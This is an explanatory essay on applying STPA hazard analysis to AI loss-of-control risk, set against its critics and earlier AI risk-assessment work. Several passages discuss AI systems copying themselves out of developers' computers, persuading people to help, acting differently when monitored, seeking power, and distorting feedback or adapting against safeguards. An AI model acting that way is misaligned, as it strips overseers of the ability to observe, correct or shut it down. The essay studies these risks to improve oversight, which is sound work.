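# Applying systems-theoretic hazard analysis (STPA) to AI loss-of-control scenarios

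## How STPA works and what loss of control means

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could do serious harm, ideally before the system is finished. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based it on her own model of why accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Engineers have used STPA on aircraft, cars, spacecraft and nuclear plants. Since 2022 a few researchers have also applied it to advanced AI systems that people might lose control of, but critics doubt that an engineering method can handle such scenarios. Judging that dispute requires some knowledge of each step of the method and care with the phrase "loss of control", which safety engineers and AI policy documents use for different things.

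### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers usually analyze a complicated system by studying its parts separately and combining the results. For example, they estimate how often each component fails and use those estimates to calculate a figure for the whole system. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the assumptions behind this approach. Each component must operate independently, behave the same when tested alone as it does in the system, and not be part of a feedback loop. Analysts must also be able to study the interactions between components two at a time. Older hazard analyses such as fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP depend on these assumptions, which were accurate enough for electromechanical equipment. Leveson argues that software-heavy systems often violate them.

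Her evidence is a series of accidents in which every part met its specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Those sensors were very sensitive, and the unfolding of the legs during the descent set them off. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody wrote it into the software requirements. The programmers had also set that part of the software to start early, to even out the load on the processor. The software therefore registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, although no part had broken.

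The interacting parts of a system can include people. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown in a crosswind did not trigger the switches that detect weight on the wheels, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed that they would deploy as always and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, adds a case from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where workers reported a successful pressure test although oil was already seeping into the well. The workers had followed the required procedure, but it was unsafe, and earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading worthless.

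Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact and that no part has by itself. Nobody could have told whether the lander's leg sensor was safe without knowing when the software would read it. Something therefore has to govern the interactions. In her air traffic example, airlines that each chose their own best route and time would all try to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon, so a controller with authority over them keeps the aircraft apart, though each airline gets a somewhat worse schedule.

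STPA is based on STAMP, a theory of what causes accidents. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls do not enforce the constraints that keep it safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. These controls include mechanical interlocks, maintenance routines, regulators, insurance contracts and company culture. Broken components are still one cause among others. STPA is a procedure that uses this theory to look for possible accidents in advance, while a companion method, CAST, examines accidents that have already happened.

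Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. Some of those comparisons come from MIT's workshops for STPA users, and the Handbook gives no figures for them. The accident cases give better support to the narrower claim that looking only for broken parts would have missed real disasters.

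### The four steps, worked on a train door

An automatic train door controller, an example from Thomas's 2012 report, is small enough to analyze with the full STPA procedure.

The first step settles what the analysis is for. The analysts list the losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system regard as unacceptable. Thomas counts three kinds of injury: a person falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or people remain trapped inside during an emergency. Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. Thomas names three, and the wording of the second below also takes in the moving train, as the slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* do:

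- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not at a platform.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

The distinction between hazard and loss depends on what the designers can control. They have considerable control over whether a train door opens, but not over whether a passenger is leaning on it at the time. Listing "the speed sensor breaks" as a hazard would be a mistake, because it names one cause and steers the analysts away from the others. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the doors must stay closed while the train moves." A second constraint applies if the first is violated and the doors open on a moving train. The system must then detect this and act to prevent a fall. Neither constraint specifies a device, since it is too early to choose one.

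In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what commands what and the feedback that comes back. The train crew sits at the top, the door controller below it and the doors at the bottom, with commands running down and feedback running up. The controller can command the doors to open or close, and it decides using a process model, its beliefs about the process it controls. A person's process model is a mental picture, while software usually stores one as a set of variables. The door controller needs at least three: whether the train is moving, whether it is lined up with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Each variable needs feedback to keep it up to date, so drawing the map can already expose a gap, such as a controller that must keep the doors shut while the train is moving but receives no speed signal.

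Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow from crew to controller on such a map means only that a channel for commands exists. The commands may not arrive, may be wrong, or may not be obeyed. Pilots sometimes disregard air traffic control for good reasons, and analysts examine disobedience in the later steps of the method.

In the third step, the analyst identifies the contexts in which each command would be an unsafe control action (UCA), meaning one that leads to a hazard. The Handbook lists four types, and the door controller's Open command can be unsafe in all four ways.

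| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the Open command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not give Open when the train has stopped in an emergency | H-3 |
| Given when it should not be | The controller gives Open while the train is moving | H-2 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller gives Open before the train has come to rest at the platform | H-2 |
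| Kept up too long or stopped too soon | The controller stops giving Open before the doors are wide enough for people to leave in an emergency | H-3 |

The context is the most important part of each entry, because a train would not be designed to open its doors if doing so were always dangerous. The context must describe actual conditions, such as "while the train is moving". "When the controller wrongly registers a stop" is a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step. Analysts must also keep an entry when a safeguard exists. A mechanical lock might hold the doors shut at speed, but STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts assume the lock fails.

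Analysts can find the contexts systematically by listing every combination of values in the process model and checking the command against each, as in the slides on the train door. Three yes-or-no variables give eight combinations. Giving Open creates H-2 in the six where the train is moving or out of line with a platform. Withholding Open creates H-3 in the four that include an emergency. The two sets overlap in three combinations, where the controller causes a hazard whether or not it gives the command. One of these is a train stopped between stations with a fire on board. The door controller cannot resolve this conflict, so the designers have to, perhaps by letting the doors open away from a platform once the train has stopped and by linking the emergency signal to the brakes. They would then reword H-2 to match. Such revisions are an expected part of the process in the Handbook.

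Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but the claim covers only the ways a command can go wrong. Analysts can still overlook a relevant variable. For example, a team that never considered emergencies would fill in the table and miss all four combinations in which withholding Open is dangerous.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur and how a hazard could arise even if the controller did everything right. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reports that some practitioners liked the rules for unsafe control actions but found the search for scenarios ad hoc by comparison. To fix this, he sorts scenarios into four classes according to where in the loop between controller and process the problem starts. The wording depends on whether giving a command or failing to give one is unsafe, so the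 table shows an example of each.

| Class of loss scenario | Doors open on a moving train | Doors stay shut on a stopped train in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe command despite correct feedback | The speed signal shows movement, and the controller gives Open | The emergency signal arrives, and the controller does not give Open |
| 2. Unsafe command because of bad feedback | The train is moving, and the speed signal does not show it | There is an emergency, and no signal of it reaches the controller |
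| 3. Correct command not carried out | The controller does not give Open, and the doors receive an Open command anyway | The controller gives Open, and the command does not reach the doors |
| 4. Process does not respond as commanded | The doors receive no Open command, and they open anyway | The doors receive Open, and they do not move |

Analysts still need to explain each cell, and Thomas has them look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. Causes without a failure are easy to overlook in the moving-train example. In class 1, a software rule could let the emergency button override every other input, including speed. In class 2, the wheels could lock and slide on a wet rail, so that the sensor correctly reports that they have stopped turning while the train is still moving. The Handbook describes the same problem for aircraft wheels. In class 3, an Open command from the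 last platform could sit in a queue and reach the doors after departure, or a second control panel could send one. In class 4, a passenger might force the doors open by hand.

Each problem also needs its own repair, since a better speed sensor would not fix the emergency rule or the queue. To include sabotage, the Handbook adds one question at each point: how could an adversary inject, alter or block this signal?

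Thomas applies the same scheme to the Mars Polar Lander. In class 1, the touchdown signal correctly shows that the craft is in the air, but the controller cuts the engines anyway. Writing out this scenario shows that the software must be required not to cut the engines without an active landing signal, a requirement that Thomas says the real software lacked. In class 2, engineers ask what a sensor that is working normally would have to detect to report a landing, and then what could produce that in mid-air, which leads them to the vibration.

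Thomas lists fourteen applications of the four classes, from nuclear plants to software at Google, and reports that every one found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Six of the fourteen are MIT theses or dissertations, and he took part in several of the others. The list also doesn't show how many scenarios the method missed. He concedes that the classes add rules and take longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether they take longer to use. The thesis *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025) applied STPA to plans for more automated driving on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen line. In one of its scenarios, a train departs while a passenger stands undetected between the train doors and the platform doors.

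### What counts as losing control

The phrase "loss of control" has a shorter history in AI policy and a more alarming meaning. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) traces its use in California's Senate Bill 53, a United States Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the safety policies of some leading AI companies. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for analysing the risk, and that there is no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control.

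The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". One possible cause it lists is misalignment with human intent, which means that a system pursues goals other than those people meant it to have.

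The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control more strictly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review written with the help of an AI model, uses nearly the same wording. It also repeats the Report's judgement that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

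The two definitions treat recoverable losses of control differently. Suppose engineers spend an afternoon unable to shut down a model, then succeed. They have temporarily lost an ability that the Code lists, but the Report's definition would probably exclude the episode because they could regain control.

STAMP's sense is broader than either. It treats safety as the enforcement of constraints, so any breach of a safety constraint is a loss of control, regardless of its duration or cause. A train door that opens for two seconds while the train moves at walking pace counts, even if nobody falls. The Polar Lander also counts, although its software did what its programmers had specified. The machine need not resist its operators or even depart from its instructions.

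The difference shows most clearly in class 2. For example, an operator may have a working switch to shut an AI system down, but monitoring that never shows the system is doing harm. On a plain reading of the Code's definition, this operator still has the ability to shut the model down. In STAMP's terms, the operator has already lost control, because the missing feedback kept them from giving the command that safety required. The Code's three verbs also fit the method well. Directing, modifying and shutting down are commands from people to a model, and an analyst can examine each one using the four types of unsafe control action and the four classes of scenario.

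*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea of humans losing the ability to control increasingly advanced AI. It includes fast scenarios, such as a system copying itself out of its developer's computers, and slow ones in which people gradually lose their influence.

Because STAMP is so broad, an analysis can list many real losses of control in the engineering sense without including anything close to the Report's scenario of irreversible loss of control. Whether it includes that scenario depends largely on the first step, when the analysts list the hazards. The later steps look for ways those hazards could arise, so if "people can no longer shut the model down" is not on the list, the analysis may never reach it.

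According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers who sign the Code commit to a structured process for identifying serious risks and to writing scenarios for each one, which is close to what STPA produces. They also commit to estimating the risk, but STPA supplies no probabilities. Thomas argued in 2012 that for software errors and flawed requirements, such numbers mostly measure the engineers' own ignorance.

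## The claim that loss-of-control scenarios cannot be analysed

Like Thomas, some critics of AI risk research distrust probabilities. They also question whether anyone analysing a loss of control would have a definite system to study, or any evidence about how it fails.

The argument that loss-of-control scenarios are beyond hazard analysis comes from several texts, most of them about AI safety in general, and no single critic makes all of it. It contains four objections: nobody has drawn a boundary around the system and its conditions of use; there is no record of past failures to learn from; the AI system may adapt to the controls people place on it; and there may be no person or institution able to enforce the safety constraint, especially when it has to hold across a whole society. Each objection needs its own test because an answer to one could leave the others unanswered.

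### A system without a boundary

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, that a general-purpose AI model has so many applications that evaluating its risk and safety is "intractable". She starts from aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Engineers of self-driving cars likewise specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car should work properly, since a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. A general-purpose AI model has no such domain, because people can use it for almost anything.

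The number of combinations an STPA analyst has to check supports the claim. Thomas's train door example has three yes-or-no variables and so only eight combinations, but ten such variables give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. The main difficulty, however, is choosing the variables. Thomas could choose his because he knew what a train door is for, and nobody has equivalent knowledge about a model with no fixed purpose.

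A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the same gap in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*. At the contributor's former engineering firm, everyone knew what each subsystem had to do, such as deliver a measurement every so many milliseconds within set limits of noise and drift. The contributor then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, doing Jeff Bezos's job. Nobody would know what it should be doing at any given time, and the contributor thinks this is the whole point of having an AGI.

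Gebru and Torres draw a harsher conclusion. Most of their 2024 paper concerns the ideas behind the push for AGI, which they trace to the eugenics movement, but they also make the engineering argument that this push has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper). If a system's makers present it as fit for any task, nobody can design tests to determine which uses to rule out.

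Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, reaches a similar position from Leveson's work. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that claims about the safety of software mean nothing without its context of use, and that engineers have to state safety goals for the whole system before deriving from them what the model must do. He also faults the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for not explaining how its risks, including loss of control, were chosen or how complete the list is. STPA's first step is meant to make such choices explicit.

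An analyst also has to decide where to draw the system boundary. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the example of crime-prediction software. Its developers may remove some measurable bias from the model's output, but officers who already over-police certain neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version. An analyst who draws the boundary around the software misses this problem, so Dobbe would include the police practices and the source of the data.

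All this counts heavily against analysing the safety of a model in general, but much less against analysing one installation. Khlaaf's own remedy is a separate risk assessment for each application. Some hazards also don't depend on the task. Analysts can state the hazard "people can no longer shut the model down" without knowing whether the model is drafting contracts or running experiments.

To answer the objection, analysts have to specify a particular deployment, including the model's tools and permissions, its work, the people who supervise it and the conditions under which the results hold. In loss-of-control scenarios, unlike in Khlaaf's highway example, one of the feared outcomes is that the AI system operates outside the conditions its developers set. Analysts therefore cannot assume that the system will stay within those conditions, and have to include its leaving them among the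 hazards.

### No record of failures

Engineers can predict how often a valve will fail because many similar valves have already failed. Khlaaf explains that hardware methods rely on measured failure rates, such as the average time between failures. Software faults come from design flaws and recur whenever the same conditions do, so they have no random rate to measure. Safety engineers compensate by applying stricter development techniques where a fault would have worse consequences. Khlaaf argues that neither approach transfers to machine learning. The failures are new in kind and vary unpredictably, so nobody can quantify them or settle what level of risk is tolerable. These models do not yet have equivalents of the formal verification and comprehensive testing that give engineers confidence in ordinary software.

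Khlaaf's own scheme has a similar gap. It ranks each hazard by severity and frequency, but she leaves the estimation of likelihoods outside the scope of her paper. Her template includes a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients, a hazard she rates critical and probable. A hospital could check that rating by testing the classifier on its patients, but nobody can run such a check on an AI system slipping out of human control.

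The most detailed criticism of these probability estimates comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with drivers from the same city. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate the chance of building a superintelligent system or losing control of it.

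A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a missing record of past events. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency depends on size, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts. The unknowns in AI concern technological progress and governance, which follow no comparable physical relationship.

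This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasters with a strong general record. The upper quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, and the lower quarter of the forecasters gave figures near zero.

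Forecasters' past accuracy cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious one who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The cautious forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet the two disagree on only about one event in a hundred, and the rules used to score forecasts barely penalize this error. Showing reliably which forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common rule, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

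A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities hold forecasters to account and complement tools such as scenario planning. The accountability argument works for milestones that arrive within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support such forecasts. It does little for an event that would leave nobody alive to check the forecast.

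STPA avoids most of this criticism because it produces no probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the use of extinction forecasts in public policy, but they accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can give qualitative insight. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe adopts Leveson's view that there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilities, and he wants engineers to state explicit constraints and check whether anything enforces them.

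The lack of an accident record still causes two problems. Analysts have no past accidents to check their scenarios against, and a fictional scenario looks as orderly in an STPA table as a documented one, such as a train wheel sliding on a wet rail. Analysts also need to rank a long list of scenarios, usually by frequency, which is hard to estimate without a record.

To meet the objection, analysts would have to connect each scenario to something observed, such as an experiment, an incident in a weaker system or a mechanism familiar from other industries. They would also need to explain how they ranked the scenarios and where any numbers came from. They would need to be careful when extrapolating from small incidents. Scientists can use small asteroid impacts to inform estimates of large ones only because they can model the relationship between the two, and a collection of minor AI incidents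 does not provide such a relationship.

### A process that may work against its controls

Fixing the queue that delivers an old Open command to the train doors after departure does not make the wheel sensor more likely to give a false reading. The doors have no goals, so analysts can fix one cause of a hazard without making another more likely. This might not be true of an AI system whose goals conflict with its operators'. If they closed one route to a hazard, it might find another, and the feedback it gave them might depend on what it expected them to do next.

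Khlaaf and Dobbe say little about a system of this kind, but some of their arguments are relevant to it. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects a system's surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. She warns AI researchers against using threat modelling, a security technique, to look for harms a model might cause. An AI system that resists its operators fits neither category neatly, because it is both the source of the harm and the adversary. Khlaaf accepts that a safety analysis can contain a threat model, since a threat can count as a type of hazard. But the adversary she describes is outside the system, and so, by implication, is the one in the STPA Handbook who injects or blocks signals.

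She also argues, more fundamentally, that formal methods assume engineers determine what a system does when they design it. The design of a machine learning model, she writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Engineers could read the Polar Lander's software and see when it would cut the engines, but they cannot tell from a neural network's architecture whether the trained model will cooperate with people who try to correct it. In July 2023 a participant in a system safety mailing list raised the same worry under the heading *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, asking how anyone can run a hazard analysis on a system that they do not understand and that will probably fail now and then for unknown reasons.

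Dobbe discusses a milder form of adaptation. He cites Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of safety research, who found that systems tend to move toward higher risk, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates. Rasmussen thought this movement was predictable and therefore manageable. Dobbe adds that behaviour may change in anticipation of an audit. Safety engineers thus already have experience with organizations that adapt to their overseers. They have much less experience with machines that might do so, and a machine might not respond to the same pressures as a company under a tight budget.

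Analysts can begin to answer this objection by treating the AI system as a controller whose process model may include beliefs about its overseers. Their loss scenarios should then cover feedback that the AI system has distorted as well as feedback that is wrong by accident. For each new safeguard, they need to ask how the system might respond to it. They also have to state how capable they assume the system to be, because a safeguard may work on one model and fail on its successor.

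In her paper, Khlaaf also objects to researchers who equate safety with alignment, since a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. Analysts who look only for AI that disobeys would miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

### Constraints that nobody may be able to enforce

Dobbe's 2022 chapter sets out four conditions from system safety for controlling any process. The train door controller meets all four, but each is in doubt for the people who oversee a general-purpose model.

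| Condition | Train door controller | People overseeing a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the controller has a constraint to enforce | Keep the doors closed while the train moves | Nobody can list everything that the model should not do |
| Action: the controller can affect the process | It can open and close the doors | They can stop the copies they run, but perhaps not in time, and perhaps not copies elsewhere |
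| Observability: the controller can find out the state of the process | It receives a speed signal | Tests miss hazards because test conditions differ from real use |
| Model: the controller has an adequate picture of the process | It tracks movement, position and emergencies | Developers understand little of how the model works inside |

The observability and model entries follow difficulties that Dobbe cites from the *International AI Safety Report*. His own example of missing conditions is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials using automated risk profiles wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and some families lost their homes. The system influenced decisions about these families, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, did not model what a false accusation would do to a household and lacked safeguards.

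A person with the authority and means to intervene may still fail to do so, as two crashes involving automated driving show. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a truck. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design had permitted long periods of inattention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone, and the Board also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its poor safety culture. An analyst who writes "the operator stops the model" has therefore named a control without showing that it will work.

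The difficulty grows as the analysis includes higher levels of control. Leveson's control structures extend up to company managers, regulators and legislatures, and Dobbe wants analysts to include those levels. But he also notes that competition leads AI companies to give risk management low priority, and that the companies know far more about their systems than governments do. Even in commercial aviation, which is known for its safety culture, Boeing bypassed checks on the 737 MAX under competitive pressure before two of the aircraft crashed.

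Gradual scenarios are harder still for STPA. If people lose influence over decades as they hand decisions to AI systems, each handover may look reasonable, and the analyst may find no command to mark as unsafe. There may also be nobody able to redesign the arrangement afterwards.

An analyst who checks every possible controller and finds that none meets the four conditions has still produced an important result. Dobbe similarly suggests that system safety methods can help people judge whether to use an AI system at all. A convincing analysis would name the controller for each constraint and give evidence for each condition. Where a condition fails, the analysts would have to state the consequence, which may be that nobody should deploy the system. Recommending "improved oversight" would conceal the gap. For a constraint on a whole society, they would also have to say which institution could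 act on the finding and with what powers.

### Who rejects hazard analysis

Only Gebru and Torres come close to rejecting the analysis of loss-of-control scenarios. They argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system, and they urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Their complaint is about the kind of system being studied, and a bounded deployment with a named task is much closer to what they ask for. A good analysis of one would still not persuade them that anyone should build AGI.

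Khlaaf criticises risk assessment but also practises it. She rejects methods that assume random hardware failures, such as FMEA, for AI models, and she names STPA among the techniques that are "additionally necessary" for behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. She complains that AI researchers had done little to adapt system safety methods. She extends this criticism to a 2022 framework for code-writing models that she co-wrote, because it left unclear how to carry out the assessment across many applications.

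In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe presents Leveson's lessons to people who work on AI and recommends STPA by name. He warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to apply straightforwardly, because the flexibility of AI systems makes process models and control structures hard to write. In his 2025 response, he is more pessimistic about general-purpose models and thinks a simpler system may be the more logical choice for many safety-critical uses. He presents this as a conclusion from system safety, and he still urges policymakers to use its methods.

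Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss hazard analysis. They do not object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity, and they describe their argument as empirical, so better evidence could in principle change their minds. Their essay and the other critics' texts date from before June 2025, when researchers published an STPA of an AI research agent working inside a company.

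## 2022 to early 2025: first proposals and analyses of existing AI systems

Researchers had been borrowing methods from safety engineering for about three years when that study appeared. Some applied them to existing products, such as a code-writing model and an insulin pump. Others recommended them for much more capable systems that people might lose control of.

### Hazard lists for a code-writing model and for existential risk

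Codex was an OpenAI language model that wrote computer code, partly through the GitHub Copilot assistant. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed the risks of offering Codex to outside users. Khlaaf later criticised this framework.

A risk assessment normally assumes that engineers know what a system can do and how it fails. Nobody yet knew this about Codex, so the team began by testing it. Codex could handle instructions that related two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It did badly on programs that run several processes at once, and it could not turn high-level requirements, such as those for an aircraft, into software.

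The team then looked for hazards in six areas: how people might use Codex, its alignment, its design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each of the twenty combinations corresponds to a decision, from accepting the risk without review to stopping operations at once.

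The ratings depend heavily on judgement, as two examples show. The team rated the danger that hostile states or groups would use Codex to build weapons systems 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex was not yet good enough. A better model would invalidate that rating, so they called for continuous evaluation. They rated Codex's tendency to add bugs to code that already had some 2B, which means stopping operations. They expected controls such as security-scanning tools to reduce this to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior managers. One step on a scale of estimated probabilities therefore determines whether operations must stop or managers can decide, and the team concede that they could not always get numerical data.

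Khlaaf and colleagues call their approach "reminiscent of" a preliminary System Hazard Analysis, an established technique that sorts hazards by subsystem. The approach is structured but has no control structure and no unsafe control actions. They use "alignment" to mean how well the model's behaviour matches what its user intends, so their alignment hazards are copied bugs and code that looks right but does something else, not a model that works against its users. The hazard closest to STAMP's concepts is a programmer who trusts Codex too much and stops checking its output, because that programmer has a wrong process model.

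Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had much more powerful systems in mind. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They wanted to give AI researchers the vocabulary of risk analysis, including this equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, in which case the risk has no limit. Nobody could put numbers into this equation, so it is mainly an argument for prevention.

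They also measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99.99 percent reliability is four nines. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If existential catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, an extra nine would make civilisation last ten times longer on average. This explains why further improvement would be worthwhile, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the reliability of a system that has never been built.

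Their list of hazards, which they label speculative, has eight entries:

- weaponisation
- enfeeblement, in which people hand over so many tasks that they can no longer govern themselves
- the erosion of people's ability to reason and agree on facts
- objectives that only approximate what people want
- the locking-in of one group's values
- unexpected new abilities or goals
- deception
- power-seeking

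The last two come closest to describing a system that resists correction. Their example of deception is Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only during monitoring, and they suggest that future AI systems could also change their behaviour when monitored.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Leveson and include a simplified version of one of her control structures. Like her, they object to searching for a single root cause, so they argue that safety researchers need not show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. But it is hard to check whether an indirect contribution helps without following a hazard through a control structure, and they set out no procedure for doing that. They work through the example of anomaly detection, a field of research, and end with a worksheet for assessing research papers.

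### The older methods

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked which established techniques companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should adopt. They started from an international standard on risk assessment and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They chose ten of more than 100 techniques, leaving out fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, which are three of the best-known forms of hazard analysis.

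A fault tree starts with an event that engineers want to prevent and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Suppose train doors can open on a moving train only if the controller wrongly commands them to open and a mechanical lock also fails. If each failure independently happens once in a thousand journeys, both happen together once in a million. But if one software fault both sends the command and releases the lock, the doors open once in a thousand journeys. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had already applied fault trees to a takeover by a superintelligent system in 2017. Koessler and Schuett think the method is too simple for this on its own, because it reduces causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events.

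In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system into elements, brainstorm how each could fail, and record the causes and effects on a worksheet, sometimes with a number for ranking. For the train door, one row might read "speed sensor stuck at zero; doors may open while the train is moving". The worksheet has no obvious row for a working sensor that reads zero because its wheel has locked and is sliding along a wet rail.

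A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) also goes through a system element by element, but in a workshop where a facilitator prompts participants with guide words such as "no" and "less". When the doors should open, "no" means they stay shut and "less" means they open only partway. The prompts resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action, but HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, so it can miss cases where the intention was wrong or incomplete, as in the Mars Polar Lander's software.

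A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the controls meant to prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls meant to limit them on the right. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model that copies itself during or just after training. The causes include access to extra hardware and people the model has persuaded to help. Preventive controls include keeping the computers off outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. One consequence is that the company may not know whether it has found every copy, so it needs automatic detection and an emergency plan. The diagram is quick to draw and shows where a control is missing. It does not show how controls affect each other, and Koessler and Schuett warn that it often records what people already know.

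Koessler and Schuett sort their ten techniques into three grades. They strongly recommend lists that classify risks, repeated anonymous rounds of expert forecasting, and tables that rank risks by likelihood and consequence, and they recommend bow-ties. They place STPA in the lowest grade, "encouraged", because it takes a long time to learn and apply. They advise companies to begin with bow-ties and use STPA for complex issues. They also report that specialists still dispute its advantage over older methods, and that it may find different causes rather than more causes. This claim is weaker than Leveson and Thomas's, and it is a reason to combine STPA with another method.

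The authors excluded fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP largely because engineers developed them for hardware. They excluded methods for studying human error in routine work because no routine task at an AI company then seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They say that companies should reconsider this second exclusion if employees come to oversee a dangerous AI system. Approving or stopping such a system's actions could become that kind of routine task.

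### STPA on a hospital alarm, an insulin pump and an image generator

The most thorough use of STPA on AI in this period was on much less dramatic systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, which they have since revised, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied all four steps to three real cases, chosen to differ in the type of model and the role people played.

| System | Who decides | One of the losses | Example of an unsafe control action |
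|---|---|---|---|
| A Dutch hospital's statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies | A clinician | A baby dies or suffers injury | The data team chooses the wrong clinical variables for the model |
| A Canadian project in which an algorithm learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes | The algorithm | The patient loses comfort or autonomy | The pump does not release the required dose at the right time |
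| Image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos | The artist | Creativity or diversity declines | Developers set a safety filter so loosely that harmful images pass |

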